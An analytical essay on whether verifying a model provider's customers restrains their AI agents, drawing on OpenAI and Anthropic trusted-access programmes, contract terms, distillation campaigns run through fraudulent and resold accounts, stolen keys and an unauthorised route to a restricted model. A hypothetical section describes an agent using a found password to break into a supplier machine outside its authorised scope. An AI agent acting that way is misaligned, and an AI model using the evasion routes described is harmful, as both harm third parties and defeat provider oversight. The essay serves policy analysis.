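# Does knowing the customer constrain what the customer's AI agents do?

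## The question and the claims it depends on

Model providers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that run AI models and sell access to them. Since 2025 they have asked some customers to verify their identity before using the strongest models or working with fewer safety restrictions. Identity verification means checking that a customer is a particular real person or organisation, usually with official documents. Over the same period, many customers have moved from asking models questions to running them as agents, which take actions over many steps and can work for hours unsupervised. It is not obvious that verifying a customer's identity restrains the customer's agents at all.

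Companies pay penetration-testing firms to break into their networks before criminals do. Suppose one such firm applies to a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted customers abilities that the provider blocks for everyone else. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, the firm has to show something like a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw, and it needs a separate approval before it works for clients. The firm passes the vetting, and one evening an employee gives an agent a list of addresses on a client's network, tells it to look for a way in, and goes home. The question is what the provider knows at midnight, when the agent is still running.

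It knows the firm's legal name and registration number and has evidence that the firm does the work it claims. Whether it knows anything about the client's network depends on how access to a model works.

### How a model becomes an agent

The firm in this case is the account holder, which has the contract with the provider and is responsible for how the account is used. Its software sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program exchange messages with another. Each request includes an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to charge. The provider's computers run the model on the text and send back a reply. On its own, the model can only produce replies, so it cannot scan a network or open a file.

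A scaffold turns the model into an agent. It is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a cycle in which the customer's software sends the model a task and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model can return a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of those tools, perhaps to list the services open at a certain address. The customer's software runs the scan and sends a new request containing the earlier conversation and the result. If the result shows an outdated web server, the model may return a second tool call to test that server for a known flaw. The cycle can continue, with no person needed at any step, until the model produces a final answer, refuses or hits a limit. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement in five steps and notes that the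 application can repeat it for as many calls as the task requires.

All of this activity takes place on the firm's machines. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it, and the vast majority of tool traffic involves tools that customers write and run themselves. Anthropic publishes standard formats for some tools, including those for shell commands, file editing and browser control, but the customer's software still runs them. A few tools run on Anthropic's servers: web search, page fetching, a code sandbox and a tool that searches for other tools.

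So at midnight the provider has the text of every tool call, because its own model wrote them, and whatever output the firm's software sent back. It has no copy of the code behind the firm's tools and no independent view of the network they reach. If the model calls a tool to scan an address, the call does not show that the address belongs to the client. How much more the provider can infer depends on what data it keeps and how it analyses that data. It can halt the agent by withholding the next reply, at least until the firm's software switches to another model, but it cannot take back a command that the firm's computer has already run.

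### Where the checks came from

The model for these checks is banks' "know your customer" rules, which exist to make money laundering harder. A consultant made that comparison when OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*, OpenAI asked for a government-issued ID, let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days, and said it was responding to a small minority of developers who deliberately broke its rules. In February 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security workers fewer refusals. In April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, which Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the sensitive abilities.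 Anthropic also began checking some Claude users in 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for registration details as well. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), OpenAI was to start reviews on 20 November of outside services that connect users directly to its models.

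Providers look at the customer partly because the wording of a request often reveals little about its purpose. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gave the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to repair a program or someone about to attack it. Blocking all such requests would obstruct honest security work, and allowing them all would help attackers. Knowing who is asking gives the provider more evidence about what the request is for.

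Passing the check raises the stakes because it changes what the model will do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a demonstration in which two versions of the model are told to use a known flaw to run a harmless command on a live target. The version for ordinary verified defenders declines and offers to help check systems that the user owns. The version for customers who have passed stronger checks builds the attack, tries it on a test server, breaks in and returns the server's details. Some automatic restraints that apply to everyone else no longer apply to these customers, so providers rely partly on monitoring and partly on the customer's accountability in place of those restraints.

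### The case for deterrence

Deterrence is restraint that comes from expecting detection and a penalty. Identifying customers is meant to discourage misuse in the way that number plates discourage careless driving. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes access grounded in "verification, trust signals, and accountability". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes offering the most capable systems only through hosted services or structured agreements, with identity, logging and revocation, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes the causal claim most plainly, arguing that tying access to verified identities, declared purposes and auditable records deters misuse. Its proposal concerns the large-scale computing power needed to train AI, so it applies to model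 access only by analogy. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research firm Forrester lists deterrence of hacking among the benefits it expects from Anthropic's checks, which is a forecast rather than a measurement.

None of these spells out every step between a passport and an agent's behaviour. Put in full, the argument has five claims:

1. The verified party is who it says it is.
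2. That party, and nobody else, uses the account.
3. Someone can see misuse by its agents.
4. Getting caught costs the party something it fears.
5. A party that fears the cost can control its agents.

If all five claims hold, verifying the customer restrains what the customer's agents do. The overnight test shows why the argument needs each of them. If the firm had registered with somebody else's papers, exposure would fall on the wrong person, and the people running the agent would have little to fear. If a thief had copied the API key, the provider would hold an accurate record of a firm that knew nothing about what the agent was doing. The same problem arises without theft if the firm builds the model into a product and sells it, because the people using the product (downstream users) have no contract with the provider and may never have shown anyone an ID.

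Suppose instead that the firm is genuine and the key is safe, but the employee has secretly added a competitor's address to the list. The outcome then depends on whether the provider, the competitor or somebody else notices. The firm's own manager, for example, may read the logs in the morning. But a victim who finds an intruder typically sees network addresses and traces on a server, and has no obvious way to learn which AI account was behind them. Attribution, which means establishing which real person or organisation is behind an action, requires somebody to link those traces to the account. A verified name helps with that only once there is a record to attach it to.

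Noticing misuse is useless unless the penalty matters to the customer. An established firm stands to lose clients and perhaps its accreditation, and may be prosecuted, but a person who set up a company for one job might lose only the account. Forrester itself warned that customers who dislike the checks could switch providers or run a model on their own machines.

The claim about control of the agent is the easiest to overlook, because it hardly needed stating in older settings. The employee may be honest, fear the consequences and have written careful instructions, and the agent may still move from the client's network into a supplier's. Fear of a penalty affects the agent only through the tools people give it, the limits they set and whether they leave somebody on call.

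All five claims can hold together no more often than the least reliable one does, and usually they hold together somewhat less often. If each claim held for nine verified customers in ten and the failures were independent, all five would hold for 0.9<sup>5</sup> of them, or about 59 in a hundred. That figure is only an illustration, because real failures probably cluster (someone who lied about a name is more likely to share a key too), which would push it up. However the failures cluster, the least reliable claim still sets the upper limit. If misuse by agents is visible in only two cases in ten, better passport checks cannot make all five claims hold in more than two.

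Two qualifications support the argument. First, deterrence depends on what customers believe about detection, so a firm that overestimates the provider's monitoring may behave well even if nobody is looking. This effect is real but fragile if customers can test the limits at little risk. Second, a check can be useful without deterring anybody. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester listed blocking malicious developers among OpenAI's likely motives, along with connecting real identities to prompts that slip past safeguards. Turning a bad applicant away requires little more than accurate identity documents and some reason to distrust the person they name. But this screening happens before a customer gets access, and the overnight test concerns a firm that already has it.

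### The case against

The rival view starts from the fact that the provider checks identity only once or occasionally, while conduct is continuous. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told IT Brew in 2025 that anyone who thinks a front-door lock on an API is enough has "a false sense of security". She said that criminals get into a machine that is already logged in and hijack its credentials, and she recommended examining every interaction with the model for abnormal or criminal behaviour. She was talking about OpenAI's early check on organisations. Her criticism only partly applies to the later programmes, which add account security and monitoring, but it does apply to the idea that the identity check itself restrains conduct.

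Agents make this objection considerably stronger. An agent's next action depends on the model, the scaffold, the employee's instructions and the output of its last tool call. It may keep to the addresses it was given on Monday, then use a stored password on Tuesday to enter a system that nobody authorised it to access. The provider's file on the firm is the same on both days, so the provider can't use it to tell what the agent will do next.

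Defenders of accountability can fairly answer that it is meant to give people a reason to behave lawfully, as a number plate does for a driver, not to predict what they will do. But the employee responsible for an agent may be asleep while it acts. Fear of being held accountable can then affect the agent's conduct only through how the employee set it up, for example by restricting it to a fixed list of addresses or making it ask before it uses a password. OpenAI makes customers of Daybreak, its current security programme, responsible for staying within the approved scope, which is reasonable to the extent that a customer can keep an agent there. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of an agent's conduct its owner can settle in advance, which is an empirical question.

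The two sides agree more about what to do than their slogans suggest. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that widening access responsibly would require more certainty about the user's identity, the targets of the work, and the user's authorisation to test them. An identity document helps establish only the first. Checking the other two requires some view of the work itself, which Litan wanted providers and their customers to have. Deterrence also requires that view, because people stop fearing detection if it never happens. Providers are least confident about their ability to see the work. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026 that it may have less direct visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose of a request when customers come through third-party platforms.

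## What identity verification checks and what it leaves open

A check on a customer can address its identity, its eligibility for the programme, its purpose, its permission to test particular systems, and its conduct once it has access. For the penetration-testing firm, these are its registered name, its accreditation, its account of its business, the client's signed permission with a list of addresses, and the commands that its agent runs overnight. OpenAI and Anthropic verify the customer's identity and part of its eligibility, although people often use the word "verified" for all five. For purpose and permission, the two companies mostly accept attestation, in which the customer formally declares that something is true and takes the consequences if it isn't. An admission check cannot cover conduct, because conduct comes after the provider decides whom to admit.

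Some of the five facts can be true while others are false, so more certainty about a firm's name does little to establish the rest. A firm can be exactly who it claims to be and have no good reason to build attack tools. It can hold a good accreditation and lie about its plans, or be honest about its plans and misread the list of addresses.

### How OpenAI admits a customer

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and now goes by the name Daybreak. Individuals and organisations take different routes into it.

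An individual has to secure the account before the identity check starts. OpenAI requires a paid plan and at least two ways of signing in, one of them a physical security key. The key is a small device that uses a stored secret to answer a challenge from the website at login, which makes the secret much harder to steal than a password. Enrolling also turns off passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. OpenAI accepts a key only if the secret cannot leave the device, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify.

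According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, a company called Persona runs the next stage, an ID check that involves a government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Biometric Update describes the ID check as connecting a real person to the account and the hardware key as protecting that account at later logins. Neither control covers what the person does after logging in, so someone who logs in with the key and starts an agent faces no further check from either until the next login.

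The identity check can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised and took responsibility, but did not say whether any of those accounts belonged to people who would have failed a working check.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. An owner of the company's account applies and may have to complete an intake form. Persona may then email the contact named on the form to carry out a "know your business" check, which verifies the company's identity. After that, OpenAI does its own eligibility and suitability checks, decides which tier the company qualifies for, and tells its administrator when access is ready. The controls for the relaxed safeguards are off by default, and the administrator turns them on for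 particular staff or projects. Staff therefore get access through their own company's administrator, and the person who leaves an agent running overnight may not be the one who showed an ID.

Deciding who is eligible takes more judgement than verifying identity. OpenAI weighs the results of its identity and trust checks, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. It turns down individuals under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or describe the checks behind it. That probably makes the checks harder to game, but it also leaves outsiders with little idea of how demanding they are.

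A customer's stated purpose matters mainly in the choice of tier. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, and Daybreak Red extends this to attack work such as building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Red requires separate approval and is open only to organisations, except for a few individuals who already have it. With OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue customers get the same safeguards as everybody else. A company therefore can't get access to exploit development by describing itself as a defender, but within a tier OpenAI starts from the company's own description of the work.

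Permission to test a particular system gets the least scrutiny. OpenAI restricts customers to systems that they own or have explicit authorisation to assess, but its published onboarding steps don't include showing OpenAI that authorisation or listing the targets. If a customer contacts support about a blocked request, OpenAI asks whether the task involves systems the customer owns or may test. It also asks customers not to send exploit targets or confidential data about third parties unless it specifically requests them. This is reasonable because a support ticket is a poor place to keep a list of vulnerable machines, but it means OpenAI can't check the customer's answer against a list of targets unless it requests one.

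OpenAI acknowledges in its current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that asking for identification and professional use is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It expects these measures to reduce the risk "meaningfully" in combination with its existing safeguards, but does not estimate how much of the reduction comes from knowing the customer.

### What the customer signs

Where OpenAI doesn't check something, it usually makes the customer promise it. The fullest set of promises is in the participant terms of August 2026, which still use the name Trusted Access for Cyber. The terms appear in English on OpenAI's Telugu-language application form for the programme. Current Daybreak guidance repeats several of these conditions.

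The employee who submits the application declares that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, after reasonable inquiry. The company warrants that the answers are "true and correct in all respects", so an honest mistake by the employee can still put the company in breach. The company must also tell OpenAI about material changes. A false answer, or a failure to report that an answer has gone out of date, counts as a material breach, which in ordinary contract law is one serious enough to justify ending the agreement.

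The company may use its access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only through its own personnel who have a valid need for it. It may not share or sell the access without OpenAI's written consent. The terms prohibit unauthorised access, credential theft and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others), among other things, but allow authorised testing. Penetration testers do most of these things in their work, so whether the terms permit an action mostly depends on whether it was authorised.

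The most important clause for agents makes the customer "responsible for all activities that occur using the Approved Access Credentials", which cover the organisation's ID, its API keys and the individual user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The clause makes no exception for software that acts without instructions or for a thief who has copied a key. OpenAI has to show only that the activity happened under those credentials, not that anyone at the customer organisation intended it.

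Customers must also notify OpenAI immediately if they know of, or reasonably suspect, unauthorised use of the credentials, including use for an unapproved purpose. These reports could give OpenAI information it has no other way of getting. But the duty may also discourage monitoring, because a company that regularly reads its agents' logs will find more to report than one that never does, and it may lose its access by reporting. The words "reasonably suspects" cover a company that ignores an obvious warning, but they do not clearly require companies to check for unauthorised use.

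OpenAI has two main remedies. The first is to take any action it considers necessary, including suspending access without a refund, demanding more documents or adding conditions. It can act quickly because it doesn't need a court ruling or even agreement on the facts. The second is an indemnity, which requires the customer to cover any money a third party recovers from OpenAI because of a use that broke these terms, plus reasonable legal fees. Limits on the customer's liability in the main services agreement do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally accept the clause are exempt.

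An uncapped indemnity is a serious threat to a bank but less so to a two-person consultancy, because OpenAI can't recover more than the company's assets and insurance will cover. The indemnity also protects only OpenAI, so a business whose network an agent has damaged would still have to bring its own claim against someone.

### How Anthropic's programme compares

Anthropic divides its Cyber Verification Program more finely than OpenAI divides its own, and publishes more about the evidence it wants. Until October 2026, the program had a single level of access. Anthropic's approval email to one customer that September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), lifted default blocks on work that can serve attack or defence ("dual-use" work), such as basic penetration testing. It kept blocks on ransomware, mass data theft and command-and-control systems, which attackers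 use to direct machines they have hacked.

In the email, Anthropic also limited the change to the uses the applicant had described, subject to continuing monitoring, and reserved the right to revoke or narrow it if the activity went beyond them. But it lifted the blocks for a broad category of work across the organisation's account, so enforcing the narrower limit depended on monitoring. A customer that had described tests on its own payment site and then tested somebody else's would apparently have met no default block on the dual-use steps.

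Since 6 October Anthropic has offered three tiers. They line up roughly with OpenAI's two, with an extra level at the top.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Sorting and fixing vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research |
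| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security operations, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, building attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attack testing of critical systems such as power grids |

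In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Its general usage policy still applies.

Anthropic's admission rules for Red Team Access require evidence for some claims and accept assurances for others. A testing firm without a recognised credential must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certifications, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is decent evidence that the firm exists and does the work. However,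 the firm only has to attest that it runs background checks, uses company-controlled devices and restricts outbound network traffic. Anthropic enforces some account settings technically, but it can't verify an applicant's background checks that way.

Anthropic's rules on permission are stricter than OpenAI's published ones in one respect. In-house and government red teams, which look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, must assure Anthropic that someone with authority over the target systems approves every test beforehand. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for this, and the applicant gives it before most of the tests have been chosen. The evidence list for outside testing firms has no such requirement, although their work is on other people's networks. To get the separate approval for client work, a firm explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and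 names a company officer who signs off. The approval covers a service as a whole, so Anthropic does not get a list of the addresses to be tested in each job.

Eligibility can also depend on facts that have little to do with the applicant's honesty. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Two firms with equally genuine identity documents could therefore get different decisions. Anthropic uses verification data only to confirm who the customer is.

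On a strict reading, neither provider's admission process verifies that a customer may test a given machine. Anthropic comes closer by asking some applicants to confirm that they have a procedure for checking this. It would be hard to do much better at admission, because a busy testing firm might take on a new client every week, and the provider would have to examine each letter of permission and find out whether the person who signed it had the authority to.

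### The container and the contract

Even identity checks that work well are limited when the user is an agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung reviewed about 80 sources on how organisations identify agents in *AI Identity* (2026). They concluded that every current mechanism authenticates the container of an agent's identity, such as a key, token or certificate, but not the content, by which they mean the model, the instructions that constrain it and the intent behind its next tool call.

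SPIFFE, the most mature of the surveyed standards, issues short-lived certificates to running programs. Before issuing one, the software checks which user account is running the program, which packaged copy of the code it came from and which cloud machine it is on. This stops a rogue program on the same machine from simply requesting another program's certificate. Newer designs also require a new signature on each request, so a thief who copies a token can't use it without the matching secret key. A company that adopted all of this would know with some confidence which program was connected.

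Identity verification does not show what an agent is about to do. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent with valid credentials can act outside its mandate a moment after presenting them. Hostile text in a web page might redirect it, or it might invent a nonsensical tool call. In what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, an attacker tricks the agent into using its privileges on the wrong target, so the attacker doesn't need to steal them.

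An obvious response is to verify the model as well. One proposal that Otsuka and colleagues discuss is to include a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity record, so that altering the model invalidates the record. This would usefully catch a swapped or tampered model. But the same model can produce different actions even from the same input, so knowing exactly which model is running is not enough to predict its next action.

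The argument is conceptual and gives no estimate of how often agents stray. As a claim about authentication it seems right, and nearly true by definition, because a test of whether a key is genuine doesn't test anything else. Authentication is still useful for accountability. The participant terms make the customer responsible for whatever happens under certain credentials. To apply that clause, OpenAI needs to know which credentials were used, which authentication establishes. It doesn't need to inspect the agent's instructions or work out why the agent acted as it did. Employers and owners of dangerous animals are similarly often liable for behaviour that nobody could have verified in advance.

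Otsuka and colleagues address what anyone can know before an agent's next action, while the argument from the contract is about who is responsible for that action afterwards. The two arguments conflict only if someone offers the contract as evidence that the agent will behave.

### An agent outside the agreed range

OpenAI does not let ordinary Daybreak customers use their access for security services they sell to others, so the firm from the overnight test would need a separate partner arrangement. A retailer's in-house red team could apply to either provider, so it is a better example for comparing how much each argument explains.

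The retailer's head of infrastructure approves a test of 256 addresses on the company's network. During the night, the agent finds a password in a configuration file. It tries the password on a machine named in the file, gets in, and copies a list of user accounts. The machine belongs to the retailer's payroll supplier and is outside the 256 addresses. Nobody had told the agent to go there or made it clear enough that it shouldn't.

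Everything the retailer told the provider is still true. It is the company it claimed to be, its red team is real, its purpose was defensive, and someone with authority approved the test in advance. A more thorough identity check would have confirmed the same facts. But the supplier never agreed to the test, and nothing in the application would have revealed that.

The credentials were also valid throughout, as expected from the container argument. Giving the agent its own certificate would have changed nothing at the supplier's end, because the machine accepted any working password. The command might not have looked suspicious either. Trying a discovered password is routine in penetration testing but is a break-in if the address isn't authorized, and the two commands might differ by only a few digits. Anthropic could hardly put this on its list of prohibited activities, since Red Team Access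 exists to permit that kind of work. A delegated credential that named the 256 addresses could help, but only if software checked it before allowing each connection.

The contract is more useful here. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which Daybreak customers must accept, prohibits compromising a system "in excess of granted authorization". The policy lists this as an alternative to malicious intent, so the retailer can't defend itself by showing that it meant no harm. If the August terms still apply unchanged, the retailer is responsible for the login, must report it on finding out, and may lose its access the same morning. If the supplier sues OpenAI and wins, the retailer pays. A lawyer for the retailer might argue that the reporting duty doesn't apply, because it covers use for an unapproved purpose and the purpose here was an approved test. That argument looks weak, because the approved uses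 expressly exclude those that may cause unauthorised access. Anthropic likewise reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

These clauses take effect only when somebody notices what the agent did. Until then, the retailer is in breach of its contract without knowing it, and OpenAI has the retailer on file as the responsible party but has no reason to contact it. The agent may do the same thing again the following night.

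## Accounts used by someone other than the verified holder

The retailer in that example was at least running its own agent. An identity check is much less useful when someone other than the party on file is sending the requests. This can happen in four ways. Someone signs up with an invented identity or another person's documents. A real person passes the check and then lends or sells the account. A thief copies a customer's password or API key. A company that the provider trusts with access lets outsiders in, on purpose or through poor security.

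A false identity invalidates the first claim in the case for deterrence, and the other three failures invalidate the second. A provider that relied on its records would punish the victim of a theft. If someone had sold an account, the provider would punish the seller, who may have earned a few dollars and never seen a prompt.

### Accounts in bulk

The best-documented cases involve distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI laboratories in China, where Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude without permission. They generated over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek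 for over 150,000. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may not have looked unusually busy. The laboratories mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using tools, the abilities that make a model useful as an agent.

The laboratories gained access through commercial resale services, which hold large numbers of accounts and route customers' requests through them. One resale network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

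In a later, larger case, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second.

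Anthropic's estimate of the size of this campaign had grown a great deal over the summer. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, more than 120 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, which means the campaign sped up while Anthropic was investigating it. If not, the count missed much of the traffic because Anthropic could see only part of the campaign.

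These figures mostly concern accounts that had faced weaker checks than photo ID, so they do not prove that identity checks fail. Anthropic began asking some users for photo ID in April 2026, two months after it described the 24,000 accounts. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, lists the basic sign-up requirements as a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. The Alibaba campaign ran after the ID checks had started, but Anthropic applies them selectively and has not said how many of the fraudulent accounts had passed one. Qian writes that she could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering the check.

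There is also some evidence in favour of strict vetting. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, the models it withholds from the general public. Vetting may have kept the laboratories out, but they may instead have been able to get most of what they wanted from the models on open sale, or Anthropic may have missed some attempts. The campaigns are therefore strong evidence that banning accounts doesn't restrain a well-funded organisation, but fairly weak evidence about the effect of a passport check.

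### Identities for hire

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied the resale market. In China, people call the resale services "transfer stations", and some sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Separate businesses register the accounts, supply the phone numbers, run the forwarding software and sell to the public. The buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Qian criticizes Anthropic and the White House for treating these networks as if a few laboratories had designed them for distillation.

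The September evidence partly supports both sides. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up its own resale service through a shell company, which fits the claim of deliberate design. It also found that some of the accounts behind the Alibaba campaign carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which fits Qian's description of a shared market.

A check that requires a photo ID and a live selfie should stop someone who has only a forged document, although Qian notes that AI tools can now produce convincing fake IDs and video likenesses. Where forgery doesn't work, she reports, recruiters travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and pay real people to complete the check. She bases this on informal conversations and desk research, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. She also cites a better-supported precedent, in which black-market sellers offered iris scans from people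 in Cambodia and Kenya, for use with the digital identity project Worldcoin, at under $30 each.

In such a case the identity check works as intended, because the document is genuine and the face matches. But the provider has an accurate record of someone who will never send a request, and who could face legal trouble over what a stranger's agent did on another continent. The people using the account have no reason to care what happens to that person. They lose only the account, which Qian estimates the supply chain can replace within hours.

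Resale also makes it hard to say who "the user" of an account is. Anthropic investigated one account that turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them took about an hour to draft a grant application for virus research with possible military relevance. Verifying the account holder's identity would have put only one name on file for all of these customers.

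Some people were using Claude without knowing it. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, then presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. The threat of losing access to Claude could not deter these customers, because they did not know they were using it.

Qian slightly overstates the control that transfer station operators have in concluding that they, rather than American providers, control how the model runs for their users. An operator can secretly substitute a cheaper model, but any request that reaches Claude still runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and Anthropic's safeguards can still refuse it. However, the provider can no longer tell where the request came from or which other requests the same person sent.

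### Stolen keys

A stolen key is in some ways the hardest case for identity checks, because the customer is legitimate. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that some recent misuse involved stolen or misappropriated business customers' credentials, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary when viewed one at a time.

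Anthropic did not say how many cases "some" meant. Its statement warrants mild caution because it came with the announcement of a monitoring product that addresses the problem, though the company had little to gain from publicizing that criminals were using its customers' accounts.

Its September report describes one case in more detail. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a company's AI keys from its software vendors. They then used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, while the provider, which had correctly identified the account holder, was mistaken about who was using the account.

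The company may not have been careless, either, since the thieves got the keys from its vendors. It would still be responsible for the attacks under a contract like OpenAI's, which makes the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials. That gives companies a good reason to guard their keys and watch their bills, but it doesn't deter the thief.

Unlike a false account, a stolen one has an owner who may notice the misuse. Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, contacted a seller who was offering newly created accounts on an AI service. The seller claimed these were better than hacked accounts, which were more likely to get shut down. The seller had a history of cheating customers, so the claim is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound. Whether owners notice depends on how closely they watch their usage. An agent that makes a few hundred extra calls on a large corporate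 account may not raise the monthly bill enough for anyone to ask about it.

Theft and fraud also overlap more than the four categories suggest. According to Anthropic, resale services often pool keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals with accounts they open under false names and pay for with fake or stolen cards. A buyer may not know which kind of account is used for a given request.

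### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at breaking into computer systems for general release. It offered the model to selected organisations through a highly selective vetting scheme, Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports 12 launch partners (including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself) and about 40 other organisations.

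A handful of people in a private online forum were using the model the same day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later. They belonged to a Discord group that gathers information about unreleased AI models, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group had used the model continuously and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks. Its members said they were motivated by curiosity, and they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

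Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access to its Mythos AI model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it had found no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It does not appear to have published the outcome.

The leak came through one of a small number of suppliers that help Anthropic develop its models, not through any of the organisations Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing. Stricter customer checks would therefore not have prevented it. A provider that wants to know who is using a restricted model has to account for everyone who can reach it, including people who are not customers, such as contractors, testers and cloud staff.

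David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. This is a fair criticism of any programme that vets organisations and lets them choose the users, although this leak came about differently. Anthropic later put user caps on its most permissive security tiers, which reduces the problem. Lindner also claimed that China must already have the model if a random forum did, but this is a guess.

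The timing casts doubt on the view that a provider would notice. The outsiders had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg published the story, which came out because someone talked to a journalist. Anthropic has not publicly indicated that it had found them first. Their fairly harmless behavior probably made them harder to spot.

An episode two months later shows the same gap between knowing a customer and knowing its users. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for any foreign national, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. That may simply have been the fastest safe response, but a company would also have to do this if it knew which businesses held its accounts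 and did not know the nationality of each user.

### Names recovered from conduct

So far the evidence favours the sceptics, but Anthropic did work out who was behind the 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure, even though the names on them were of little use.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies by how the accounts behaved. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic in coordinated bursts, and request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at the laboratory. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their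 own platforms.

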